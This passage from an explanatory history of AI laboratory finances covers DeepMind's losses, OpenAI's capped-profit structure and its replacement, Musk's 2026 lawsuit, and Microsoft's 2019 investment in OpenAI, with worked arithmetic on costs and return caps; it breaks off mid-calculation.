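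DeepMind was the most expensive internally funded AI laboratory whose finances outsiders could see. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned it, but it had to publish accounts because it was a British company. *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (Lanxon, 2019) reported that DeepMind's loss had grown from £302 million to £470 million in 2018, although its revenue had almost doubled to £103 million. It had £1.04 billion of debt due within the year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet, and a written assurance of financial support for at least another year.

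DeepMind's revenue and loss together imply costs of about £573 million, of which roughly 70 percent, or £398 million, went on staff. The remaining £175 million (about $210 million) covered everything else, including computing for all of its projects. The accounts are therefore poor evidence of the cost of large experiments, though people often cited them in arguments about that cost.

In *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for *Wired*, Gary Marcus (2019), a psychologist at New York University who had founded an AI company, asked whether Alphabet would keep funding DeepMind. Marcus granted that research costs money and that true machine intelligence would be worth far more than DeepMind had spent. But he argued that DeepMind had relied too heavily on deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks), which worked in games with fixed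 rules but broke down when conditions changed slightly. DeepMind's StarCraft program, for example, played better than people on one map with one type of character, but worse on other maps or with other characters. DeepMind had found no large commercial use for the method, and its revenue was small compared with the roughly $2 billion that Alphabet had invested.

Marcus also thought the method needed too much computing for most users, and cited an estimate that AlphaGo cost $35 million to train. That is similar to Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which was based on cloud prices. Such a figure is relevant to an outsider who wants to use the method, but it is a poor guide to what Alphabet was paying.

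Marcus did not think Alphabet was being reckless. He considered a loss of $500 million a year a modest bet for a company with $100 billion in revenue, and thought it made sense for Alphabet to make several large investments in AI. But he warned that if losses kept roughly doubling each year, even Alphabet might eventually pull out. Doubling from $572 million in 2018 would have brought the loss to about $9 billion by 2022, so the worry was reasonable if the trend held. *Deep Mind's Business Model*, a satirical verse on a New York University website, went further and predicted that shareholders would refuse to go on paying before DeepMind built a general AI.

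A DeepMind spokesperson responded to the accounts by pointing to the company's usefulness inside the group, telling City AM that the team bringing DeepMind's expertise to Google was making "great strides". *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticised Marcus for turning one company's finances into an indictment of AI as a whole. It also said his essay suggested that deep reinforcement learning was a dead end, which is harsher than Marcus's guess that it would be a useful tool but would not change the world.

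Alphabet continued to fund DeepMind as its costs rose. Thomson (2020), in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, reported that Google had written off a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind in 2019 and agreed to keep funding it. DeepMind's loss for 2019 was £477 million, only 1.4 percent higher than the year before, so the doubling that worried Marcus had stopped. But its revenue rose to £266 million, and the two figures together imply that costs grew by about 30 percent.

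The size of DeepMind's loss partly reflects how Alphabet divides money among its companies. In its 2024 accounts, DeepMind described its business as research and development for other companies in the group, and some of its revenue in 2018 already came from work for Alphabet, such as cutting the cost of cooling Google's servers. An owner that is also a customer can cover a laboratory's costs by paying for services or by lending money and later cancelling the debt, but only paying for services reduces the reported loss.

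### Runs a hundred times larger

None of these companies publicly committed to a training run a hundred times as large as its biggest of 2019. A run a hundred times as large as Google's T5 run would have occupied the same 512 chips for five and a half years. Finishing it in 20 days would have required 51,200 chips, or fifty full pods. A run a hundred times as large as Meena's would have cost nearly $150 million at rental prices, well above Pesenti's ceiling.

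Their silence is weak evidence that they couldn't afford it. Companies rarely announce training runs in advance, and Google's measurements of T5 and Meena appeared more than a year after the runs. Alphabet was already covering losses at DeepMind several times larger than the cost of such a run. It may have had no good reason to think a model a hundred times as expensive would be worth the money. Published results were somewhat encouraging, since scores kept improving with larger models and longer training, and T5 alone came in sizes from about 60 million to 11 billion parameters, a roughly 180-fold range. But the results could not show how much another hundredfold increase would improve scores, or what that improvement would be worth to a product. In April 2020, Sharir and colleagues thought costs could rise further, and mentioned that people were already discussing models with 100 billion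 parameters, about nine times as many as the largest T5.

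## How OpenAI's capped-profit company was built to pay for compute

As a nonprofit with no parent company, OpenAI had to pay for computing out of donations, while Facebook and Google trained their large models on machines they already owned. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, noted that OpenAI also paid market rates for server time, which many corporate laboratories did not. The computing for its project to play the video game Dota 2 was estimated to cost millions.

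### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI's founders in 2015 included Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman and Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to make up any shortfall. By March 2024, the nonprofit had raised far less than that, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024).

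Those figures come from one of two posts of old emails that OpenAI published during Musk's lawsuit against it. The second post, from December 2024, contains OpenAI's early estimates of the compute it would need. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and blacked out parts of them, and it wanted to show that Musk had agreed that a for-profit company was needed. Other emails came out through the court case, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. The emails are still good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders were planning, since they wrote them years before the lawsuit. But some were also meant to persuade a major donor that the money was necessary.

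In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's head of research, explained to Musk why OpenAI needed more chips. Large clusters used to help a laboratory by letting it run many experiments at the same time, which he thought gave Google little advantage over a university. But researchers had recently learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, so they could run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

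A month later he estimated the plan's cost in a memo that OpenAI (2024) published with redactions. He proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. OpenAI would still have far fewer GPUs than Google or Facebook. He thought Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially each year, but he believed that AGI "can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

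Sutskever didn't say how fast the spending would rise. If the $12 million doubled each year, hardware would cost $180 million over four years, more than the roughly $135 million the nonprofit had collected from all its donors by 2024. If it grew tenfold a year, as compute did on OpenAI's chart, the total would pass $1 billion in the third year.

The $10 billion figure was little more than a guess, and Sutskever gave no calculation for it. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, while Gil at IBM later forecast 2.5 times at most. Sutskever also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would consistently win programming competitions, but neither had happened by July 2020. Because he was so optimistic about the technology, his figure was more likely to be too low than too high.

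Sutskever's $10 billion was capital expenditure, while Pesenti's ceiling applied to a single experiment, and the two are closer than they look. Sutskever observed that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers find it hard to keep a longer experiment in their heads. By the rule that Cottier and colleagues use for the value chips lose, a ten-day run on $10 billion of chips would use up

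0.32 × 10 ÷ 365 × $10 billion ≈ $88 million,

which is just below the $100 million that Pesenti thought nobody could afford. OpenAI's difficulty was that it would have to find the $10 billion first.

OpenAI's leaders considered several ways to raise the money. They dropped the idea of an initial coin offering, in which an organisation sells a new cryptocurrency to the public, and Musk said he would not have supported it. In late 2017 they negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company, but by OpenAI's account he wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and they refused. Musk then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla. OpenAI would have become an internal laboratory like DeepMind, with an immediate budget of $1 billion, but its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left OpenAI in February 2018.

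Brockman had reported in an email a few weeks earlier that the people they were talking to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He also wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because the moral high ground was its biggest tool.

On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Nine days later Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Unless OpenAI changed dramatically, he put its chance of staying relevant beside Google and DeepMind at zero. Altman was talking about OpenAI's existing plans, while Musk was talking about what it would take to compete with Google.

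### The structure announced in March 2019

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which took over most of its staff. OpenAI expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, employees and its own supercomputers. It knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much money and still protect its mission, so it designed one and called it a "capped-profit" company.

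"LP" stands for limited partnership. In such a firm a general partner is in charge, and the limited partners hold a financial share but do not manage the business. OpenAI's version worked like this:

1. An investor agreed a return cap with OpenAI in advance and put money into the partnership, becoming a limited partner. Employees who received a stake were limited partners too.
2. Each of them signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake.
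3. The company spent the money on compute and staff. It planned no commercial products at this point, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI.
4. If profits came, each limited partner would receive a share of them until the total reached that partner's cap. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the sum invested. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds.
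5. Any returns above the caps would go to the original nonprofit.

The nonprofit was the general partner of OpenAI LP, so its board controlled the company. Three of the eight directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the partnership at any time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay out money to investors or employees.

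The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Hoffman was also on the board, and OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether his foundation's investment counted as his own stake.

These terms gave investors much less protection than usual. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if its investors received nothing. In 2022 Altman told Musk in a text message that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. In exchange, investors had a chance of a very large return, which donors to the nonprofit did not have.

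### What a $10 million investment could return

The payout rule is

payout = the smaller of (profit share) and (return cap × investment),

where the profit share is everything the investor would receive over the years if there were no cap. An investor who put in $10 million in the first round could therefore receive at most 100 × $10 million = $1 billion.

Suppose this investor is entitled to 1 percent of the company's profits. That percentage and the three profit levels in the table are invented for the example. The last two columns show what would happen with a cap of 10.

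| Total profits | Investor's 1 percent | Payout, cap of 100 | Excess to the nonprofit | Payout, cap of 10 | Excess to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | none | $5 million | none |
| Middling: $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | none | $100 million | $100 million |
| Very high: $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $100 million | $9.9 billion |

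With low profits, the investor loses half the money. With middling profits, the investor makes 20 times the investment, which is below the cap of 100 times. The cap applies only when total profits pass $100 billion. At $1 trillion, the investor receives the maximum of $1 billion, and the other nine-tenths of the investor's original share goes to the nonprofit.

The cap limits an investor's return to a fixed multiple of the investment, however long the return takes. A hundredfold return is 58 percent a year over ten years and 26 percent a year over twenty. The total that OpenAI could owe investors also grows with the amount it raises, and it wanted to raise several billion dollars. If it had raised just $1 billion on first-round terms, it could have owed investors $100 billion before the nonprofit received all further profits.

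### The objection that the cap was too high

TechCrunch reported on the day of the announcement that some people thought the returns were limited in name only. It suggested that capping investors' returns at 10 or 20 times their investment might have achieved many of the same goals. Investors could still have made huge returns, and the limit would have been more than a formality.

OpenAI replied that a multiple of 100 reflected the risk of investing so early. It also expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff. In July it told Kahn that AGI would certainly be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity.

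Each side had a different outcome in mind. The critics were right if OpenAI became an ordinary successful technology company. In the middling case above, the investor keeps everything under a cap of 100, while a cap of 10 would have sent half of it to the nonprofit. If OpenAI built something worth trillions, the cap would make little difference to the nonprofit, which would receive $9 billion of this investor's share with a cap of 100 and $9.9 billion with a cap of 10. The structure therefore protected the public interest mainly in a future that many people considered far-fetched.

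A lower cap might also have put investors off, depending on how likely they thought OpenAI was to succeed. OpenAI had said the multiples would fall, but outsiders couldn't easily check this because it declined to tell Kahn the cap it had agreed with Microsoft, which was not part of the first round.

### The objection that OpenAI had betrayed the nonprofit

When OpenAI started in 2015, its founders wrote that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". TechCrunch wrote that people were understandably grumbling now that this need would influence its decisions. Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were creating a nonprofit for the good of mankind was fooling themselves, and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

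The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote a more patient assessment, *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the day after the announcement, but did not share it widely at the time because he wanted to stay out of the quarrel. According to Irpan, the critics felt betrayed because plenty of AI companies already worked for profit, and now one fewer laboratory didn't. They also asked what would prevent further changes. Having given up its nonprofit form once, OpenAI might later raise the cap from 100 to 1,000, or the directors with stakes might use their wealth to take control of the board's decisions.

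People who defended the change mostly thought there was a serious chance (perhaps 5 percent or more) of AGI in the near term. If that was right, OpenAI needed far more hardware to have any influence over how AGI turned out, and raising money from investors was a necessary evil. Irpan thought OpenAI's behaviour was consistent with this belief. He thought the critics understood the argument but suspected that OpenAI didn't believe it and was using it as a front to stay solvent.

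The emails published later are some evidence against that suspicion. Sutskever had made the same case about compute privately twenty months before OpenAI made it in public, although he too was asking for money. Even earlier, in the first message of the email archive, from May 2015, Altman suggested to Musk that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the people working on it received "startup-like compensation if it works".

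Irpan put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10 percent, yet was mildly in favour of the new company. He reasoned that OpenAI would need the money if AGI came soon. Otherwise, some interesting research would get done, and investors would lose money they had knowingly put at risk. This leaves out the possibility that OpenAI makes a fortune from products while people are still arguing about whether AGI has arrived. The profit motive would then be strong, and the nonprofit might not yet have received anything under the cap.

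OpenAI answered the charge of betrayal mainly by saying that the change was necessary and that it had safeguards. According to TechCrunch, Sutskever wrote on Reddit that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge without "massively increasing our compute investment". Jack Clark, its policy director, said OpenAI had been discussing the change with everyone involved for more than a year. Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had no obligation to license any particular technology and would refuse to if licensing it went against the mission.

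None of this ruled out the further changes that worried Irpan's critics. The voting rules could stop directors from enriching themselves under the existing structure, but OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". Readers had to trust whoever controlled the board to keep the cap.

### How OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares

The cap on profits lasted six and a half years. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but said it would turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated social purpose as well as profit. Fortune (2025) reported that the change would remove the cap. Altman said the change would make it easier to raise capital and buy other companies.

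OpenAI also linked the capped-profit structure to competition. In a passage that readers discussed in the forum thread *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), it said the structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

Taken alone, this argument is puzzling. Competition tends to reduce profits, which makes a company less likely to reach its caps, so investors should care less about removing them. Removal is worth money only to investors who think they might reach a cap, which was easier for those who had invested later at a lower multiple. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI Can't Have It Both Ways With the Money*, suggested that investors might be the most pleased. Altman's point about convenience is stronger. As Levine (2025) explained in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, different investors had claims on different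 parts of the company's future profits, and such claims are much harder to value or trade than ordinary shares.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that keeping the nonprofit in control was not enough because the existing arrangement had already failed to uphold OpenAI's mission. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), he said the company had led the industry in putting safety second since November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman.

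OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, put the value of the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of the shares at that point:

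| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent |
| Microsoft | about 27 percent |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47 percent |

All shareholders now hold the same kind of stock, with no cap on returns. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement with Microsoft that accompanied the change lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital.

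Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much the company eventually earns. In simplified form, the old structure paid the nonprofit everything left over after the limited partners had reached their caps, while the new one gives it 26 percent from the first dollar. If *V* is the total the company ever pays out and *K* is the sum of all the caps, the nonprofit does better with the shares when

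0.26*V* > *V* − *K*, or *V* < 1.35*K*.

So the shares are better for the nonprofit than the old rules if the company pays out less than about 1.35 times the total of the caps. If it pays out ten times the total, which is the least that OpenAI's phrase "orders of magnitude" would imply, the nonprofit gets 26 percent, plus whatever the warrant brings, instead of the 90 percent it would have received under the old rules. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most in the outcome that OpenAI had used to defend the cap. These figures ignore any other claim the nonprofit had on the profits before 2025, and the shrinking of its percentage whenever the company issues new shares.

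The eventual change went further than the fear Irpan recorded, that the cap would rise to 1,000. The nonprofit kept control, at least formally, because the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But almost the same people sit on both boards. When the change took effect, only one Foundation director was not also a director of the company, and OpenAI promised that a second would leave the company's board within a year.

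The new structure also made it simpler to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, said it had filed confidentially for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

### The trial in 2026

A lawsuit Musk filed in 2024 could have reversed much of this. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and profiting from it, and accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Musk wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit company and remove both men from their posts. OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion.

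At the trial in Oakland, California, Musk's lawyers argued that after 2019 OpenAI had treated the nonprofit as a shell and moved its staff and intellectual property into the company. They said it had given up its commitments to safety and open publication after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported creating a for-profit company. They also said his $38 million in donations had come with no conditions, which would mean there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. They argued that he was suing to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

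On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide between these accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years, and The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. OpenAI had announced the capped-profit company five years before Musk sued, and says it sent him the announcement in advance.

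Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. DW reported that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult, because the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on an appeal, and no court had decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors by turning to investors in 2019.

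## Microsoft's billion-dollar investment and what it bought

Musk's lawsuit revealed many of the emails, board papers and contract terms behind Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI. In early 2018, Microsoft's executives refused to give OpenAI more discounted computing, partly because they could not see what Microsoft would gain. Eighteen months later, they agreed to invest. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, traced the change through more than 200 court documents. Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents to support his case, so the record is partial.

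### The discounted Azure deal of 2016

OpenAI did its first research on Amazon's cloud, under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million and was up for renewal in September 2016. Microsoft was trying to catch up with Amazon in cloud computing with its service Azure, and signing a well-known AI laboratory as a customer would help.

Some accounts value the deal that followed at $60 million and others at $50 million. The two figures measure different things. Altman sent Musk the proposed terms on 16 September, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes them. Over three years OpenAI would receive computing with a list price of $60 million and pay $10 million for it, so the discount was worth

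$60 million − $10 million = $50 million.

Altman had already described the offer to Musk in August as a $50 million donation of compute. Musk's chief of staff later wrote that Microsoft would go ahead "for a full $50m", which GeekWire took in 2024 to mean that OpenAI would pay $50 million. An internal Microsoft email from 2017, quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, contradicts that reading. In it, the Azure executive Brett Tanzer wrote that OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 million for $60 million of services.

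Microsoft had wanted publicity in return for the large discount it was giving OpenAI. Its first draft of the agreement required OpenAI to "evangelize" Azure and try out Microsoft's software for training neural networks. Musk replied that this made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the requirement. It also agreed that either side could end the arrangement at any time.

According to Tanzer's email, Microsoft had projected a loss of $15 million over the three years. Since OpenAI was paying $10 million, Microsoft must have expected to spend about $25 million providing the service, or 42 percent of the list price. But OpenAI was on course to use up its three-year allowance in half the time.

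### The refusal of 2017 and 2018

OpenAI needed more computing mainly for its Dota 2 project. In June 2017 Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for 10,000 servers with the newest Nvidia chips. In August an OpenAI program won a one-on-one match against a professional player, and Nadella congratulated Altman. Altman replied with a proposal for the full game, which has five players on each side. He thought it would need "probably something like $300MM at Azure list prices", as quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). He added that OpenAI could pay for some of this, but not that much.

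The list price in the 2016 deal was $1.15 per GPU-hour. At that price, $300 million would rent 10,000 GPUs day and night for three years.

Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was willing to lose some money on OpenAI if he could count the loss as marketing, but not to "take a complete bath". His team estimated that the new deal would lose Microsoft about $150 million, which he told Nadella made it a non-starter. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes him as writing that, to make financial sense, the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently another way. Zander also called the figures "huge even for Microsoft".

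This was an early case of the problem Pesenti described two years later. Altman's $300 million was for a whole project with many training runs, not a single experiment above Pesenti's limit. But Microsoft had the money and turned the project down because it did not expect an adequate return, which fits the more plausible sense of "nobody can afford that".

Altman then suggested a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business. OpenAI would share its technology and intellectual property if Microsoft sponsored the Dota research. The Xbox team liked the idea, but not enough to cover the further $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits that OpenAI wanted.

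By January 2018 Microsoft's executives were discussing whether to continue the collaboration with OpenAI. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft. He complained that Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount and learning nothing from it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". He wrote that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" and that Microsoft had gained little marketing benefit. The complaint about marketing was fair, but Microsoft had accepted those terms in 2016. Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and had seen no sign of a breakthrough either.

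The main argument for paying was that OpenAI might otherwise go to a competitor. Scott worried that it would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way out. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon and produce a major innovation there. He thought Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would create nothing of unique value to its cloud provider. The executives could not be sure of that but still refused, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

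### Scott's email of June 2019

Later in 2018, Scott had dinner with Altman and learned that OpenAI had created a capped-profit company and was raising $500 million for it. According to GeekWire, he testified at the trial that he found the structure "surprising and interesting". Microsoft could now buy a share in OpenAI's future profits, which it could not have done when OpenAI was only a nonprofit asking for a discount.

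The other change was at Google. On 12 June 2019 Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, to explain why he had become "very, very worried". The email is available as a heavily redacted court exhibit, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Scott said he had been wrong to be dismissive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to see whose program could win at games. The laboratories had since used the infrastructure built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

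Scott's example was Google's BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, which gave it a year in all to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott noted that Google Search had just gained ten percentage points on one question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and that Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". He judged that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

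Microsoft was delayed because it lacked large clusters of well-connected chips, the software to run them and enough people who knew how to use both. Money was not the cause, since one training run of BERT-Large cost about $7,000 at rental prices, by the estimate given earlier. Scott wrote that Microsoft's search, vision and speech teams had very good researchers, but that their deep learning groups were small and had limited ambitions. Even with more resources, those groups would need time to learn to work at a larger scale. Google, meanwhile, was about to publish T5, which has 32 times as many parameters as BERT-Large.

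Scott was trying to win support for an investment, so he had a reason to make Microsoft's position look bad. But his six-month figure was a specific claim about his own company, which Nadella and Gates were well placed to check. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, the same day and told her it explained why he wanted to do the deal and why Microsoft's infrastructure teams would then have to deliver.

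Gates was not persuaded. In sworn testimony quoted by GeekWire, Nadella said Gates was clear about "wanting us to just do our own". Nadella said he and Scott made the decision. They had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the other approaches available at the time.

Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board that June to approve $1 billion. Scott warned in the memo that building a programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer with demands so large that Microsoft would learn what infrastructure to build by serving it. Google had such a customer in its own research laboratories.

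Gates's proposal would also have given Microsoft this kind of experience, but more slowly if Scott was right about the shortage of talent. Microsoft could not easily pursue both that proposal and the OpenAI investment. Nadella testified in 2026 that the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, GeekWire reported. Microsoft's own AI teams did without the computing that went to OpenAI. Nadella also acknowledged that Microsoft was handing much of its core development to an outside company and would depend heavily on that company.

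### How the money moved

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal on 22 July 2019. They published few of the terms, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers summarised the contracts in January 2026, in a ruling available as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Together with the announcement, her summary shows how money, computing and technology were meant to pass between the two companies:

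1. Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP. In return it became a limited partner, with a stake that it could later convert into another form and a right to as much as $20 billion of the profits.
2. OpenAI would use the money to pay its staff and to buy computing. Both the nonprofit and the company agreed to use Azure as their only cloud provider, so whatever they spent on cloud computing would go back to Microsoft.
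3. Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models.
4. OpenAI would license technology back to Microsoft, which received the exclusive right to commercialise one OpenAI model for one year. During that year OpenAI could not release the model as open source.
5. If OpenAI made a profit, Microsoft would take its share until it reached the $20 billion cap.

These terms dealt with most of the complaints of January 2018, when Microsoft had faced a $150 million loss with no stake, no licence and no assurance that OpenAI would stay. Microsoft now risked more than six times as much, but it would get a share of any success, technology for its own products and a customer that could not move to Amazon. By building the supercomputer, its engineers would also learn what Scott thought they needed to learn.

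Microsoft also had an option to invest a second billion, according to GeekWire. The option may have been left over from a larger plan. In a filing quoted by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Musk's lawyers wrote that the board had first approved $2 billion and then halved it, hoping that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The lawyers were arguing that Microsoft had pushed OpenAI away from its mission, so their account of the board's motive needs some caution.

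OpenAI (2019) presented its plans differently in the announcement, saying that its research required a lot of capital for computing power. The obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product, but that would mean changing its focus. OpenAI would rather license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing it to market. If the lawyers are right, Microsoft hoped the money would run out soon enough to change OpenAI's mind.

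### Microsoft's veto over major decisions

OpenAI's limited partners had to approve what the partnership agreement called "Major Decisions". An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, lists these as changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft's share of the contributions was 85 percent, so the other limited partners together could not outvote it.

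If that percentage counts the full $1 billion, the limited partners had contributed about $1.18 billion in total, including about $176 million from partners other than Microsoft. That $176 million was far less than the $500 million round Scott had heard about in 2018. OpenAI wanted billions, and its earlier investors had supplied only a small part of that, which helps explain why it gave Microsoft such terms.

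The public account made Microsoft's role sound smaller and did not mention the veto. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake and was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not taken up. This is compatible with the 85 percent, because a limited partner's share of the money contributed is different from its share of the whole company, in which employees also had stakes.

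The veto weakened one of the safeguards OpenAI had announced in March, its willingness to merge with another organisation to avoid a race, because from July any merger needed Microsoft's consent. The nonprofit's board still ran the company, and Microsoft could only block certain decisions, not make them. Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, according to GeekWire. This is only partly reassuring, because a company may avoid asking for something it expects an investor to refuse.

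### Hood's view of the cap and of Azure revenue

On 14 July 2019, eight days before the announcement, Hood wrote in an email to Nadella, Scott and others that the return cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", presumably meaning their market value. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", but left that to Altman.

Hood's remark is relevant to TechCrunch's suggestion that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have been a real limit. Microsoft's cap of $20 billion was 20 times its investment, a return of 35 percent a year if earned over ten years. If Hood meant this cap, she, an experienced finance chief, considered even the critics' figure generous. She may instead have meant the limit for all investors together, which OpenAI later testified was above $250 billion, although far fewer than a tenth of public companies are worth that much.

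OpenAI had promised that later investors would get lower multiples, and they did, according to FindLaw's summary of the contracts. Returns on Microsoft's next investment, $2 billion in March 2021, were capped at $12 billion, or six times the amount invested. Returns on the $10 billion it invested in January 2023 were also capped at six times, but that cap was set to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

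Hood expected Microsoft's larger gain to come from Azure. If OpenAI succeeded, GeekWire reports, she thought the revenue from Azure would far exceed any capped return. Revenue is not profit, however, and the two are hard to compare without knowing what the computing costs to provide. If that cost were 42 percent of the price, as the figures for the 2016 deal imply, Azure would keep 58 cents of each dollar. It would need about $34 billion of sales to earn the $20 billion that Microsoft could receive under the cap:

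$20 billion ÷ 0.58 ≈ $34 billion.

That is enough to rent the compute for roughly 70,000 training runs the size of T5's. Some of the sales could come from running finished models for other customers, but Hood's expectation still made sense only if spending on AI computing grew far beyond its 2019 level. Pesenti thought compute would soon become too expensive for a company's research budget, but the same growth in spending would be income for Microsoft, as long as someone else could pay for it.

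### Cash or credits

People wondered at the time whether Microsoft was investing money or only giving OpenAI $1 billion of free computing. At a TechCrunch conference in San Francisco on 3 October 2019, Altman said that the investment was "cash" and not the equivalent in Azure credits, according to *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019). Kahn had also described it as cash in July, and pointed out that some of it might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases.

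Because OpenAI had to buy its cloud computing from Azure, the distinction mattered less to Microsoft than it seems. Suppose OpenAI spends $600 million of the money on Azure at list prices, and Microsoft can supply that computing for 42 percent of the price, or $250 million. The $600 million is invented for the example. Microsoft pays out $1 billion, gets $600 million back and spends $250 million on the service, so its net cost is

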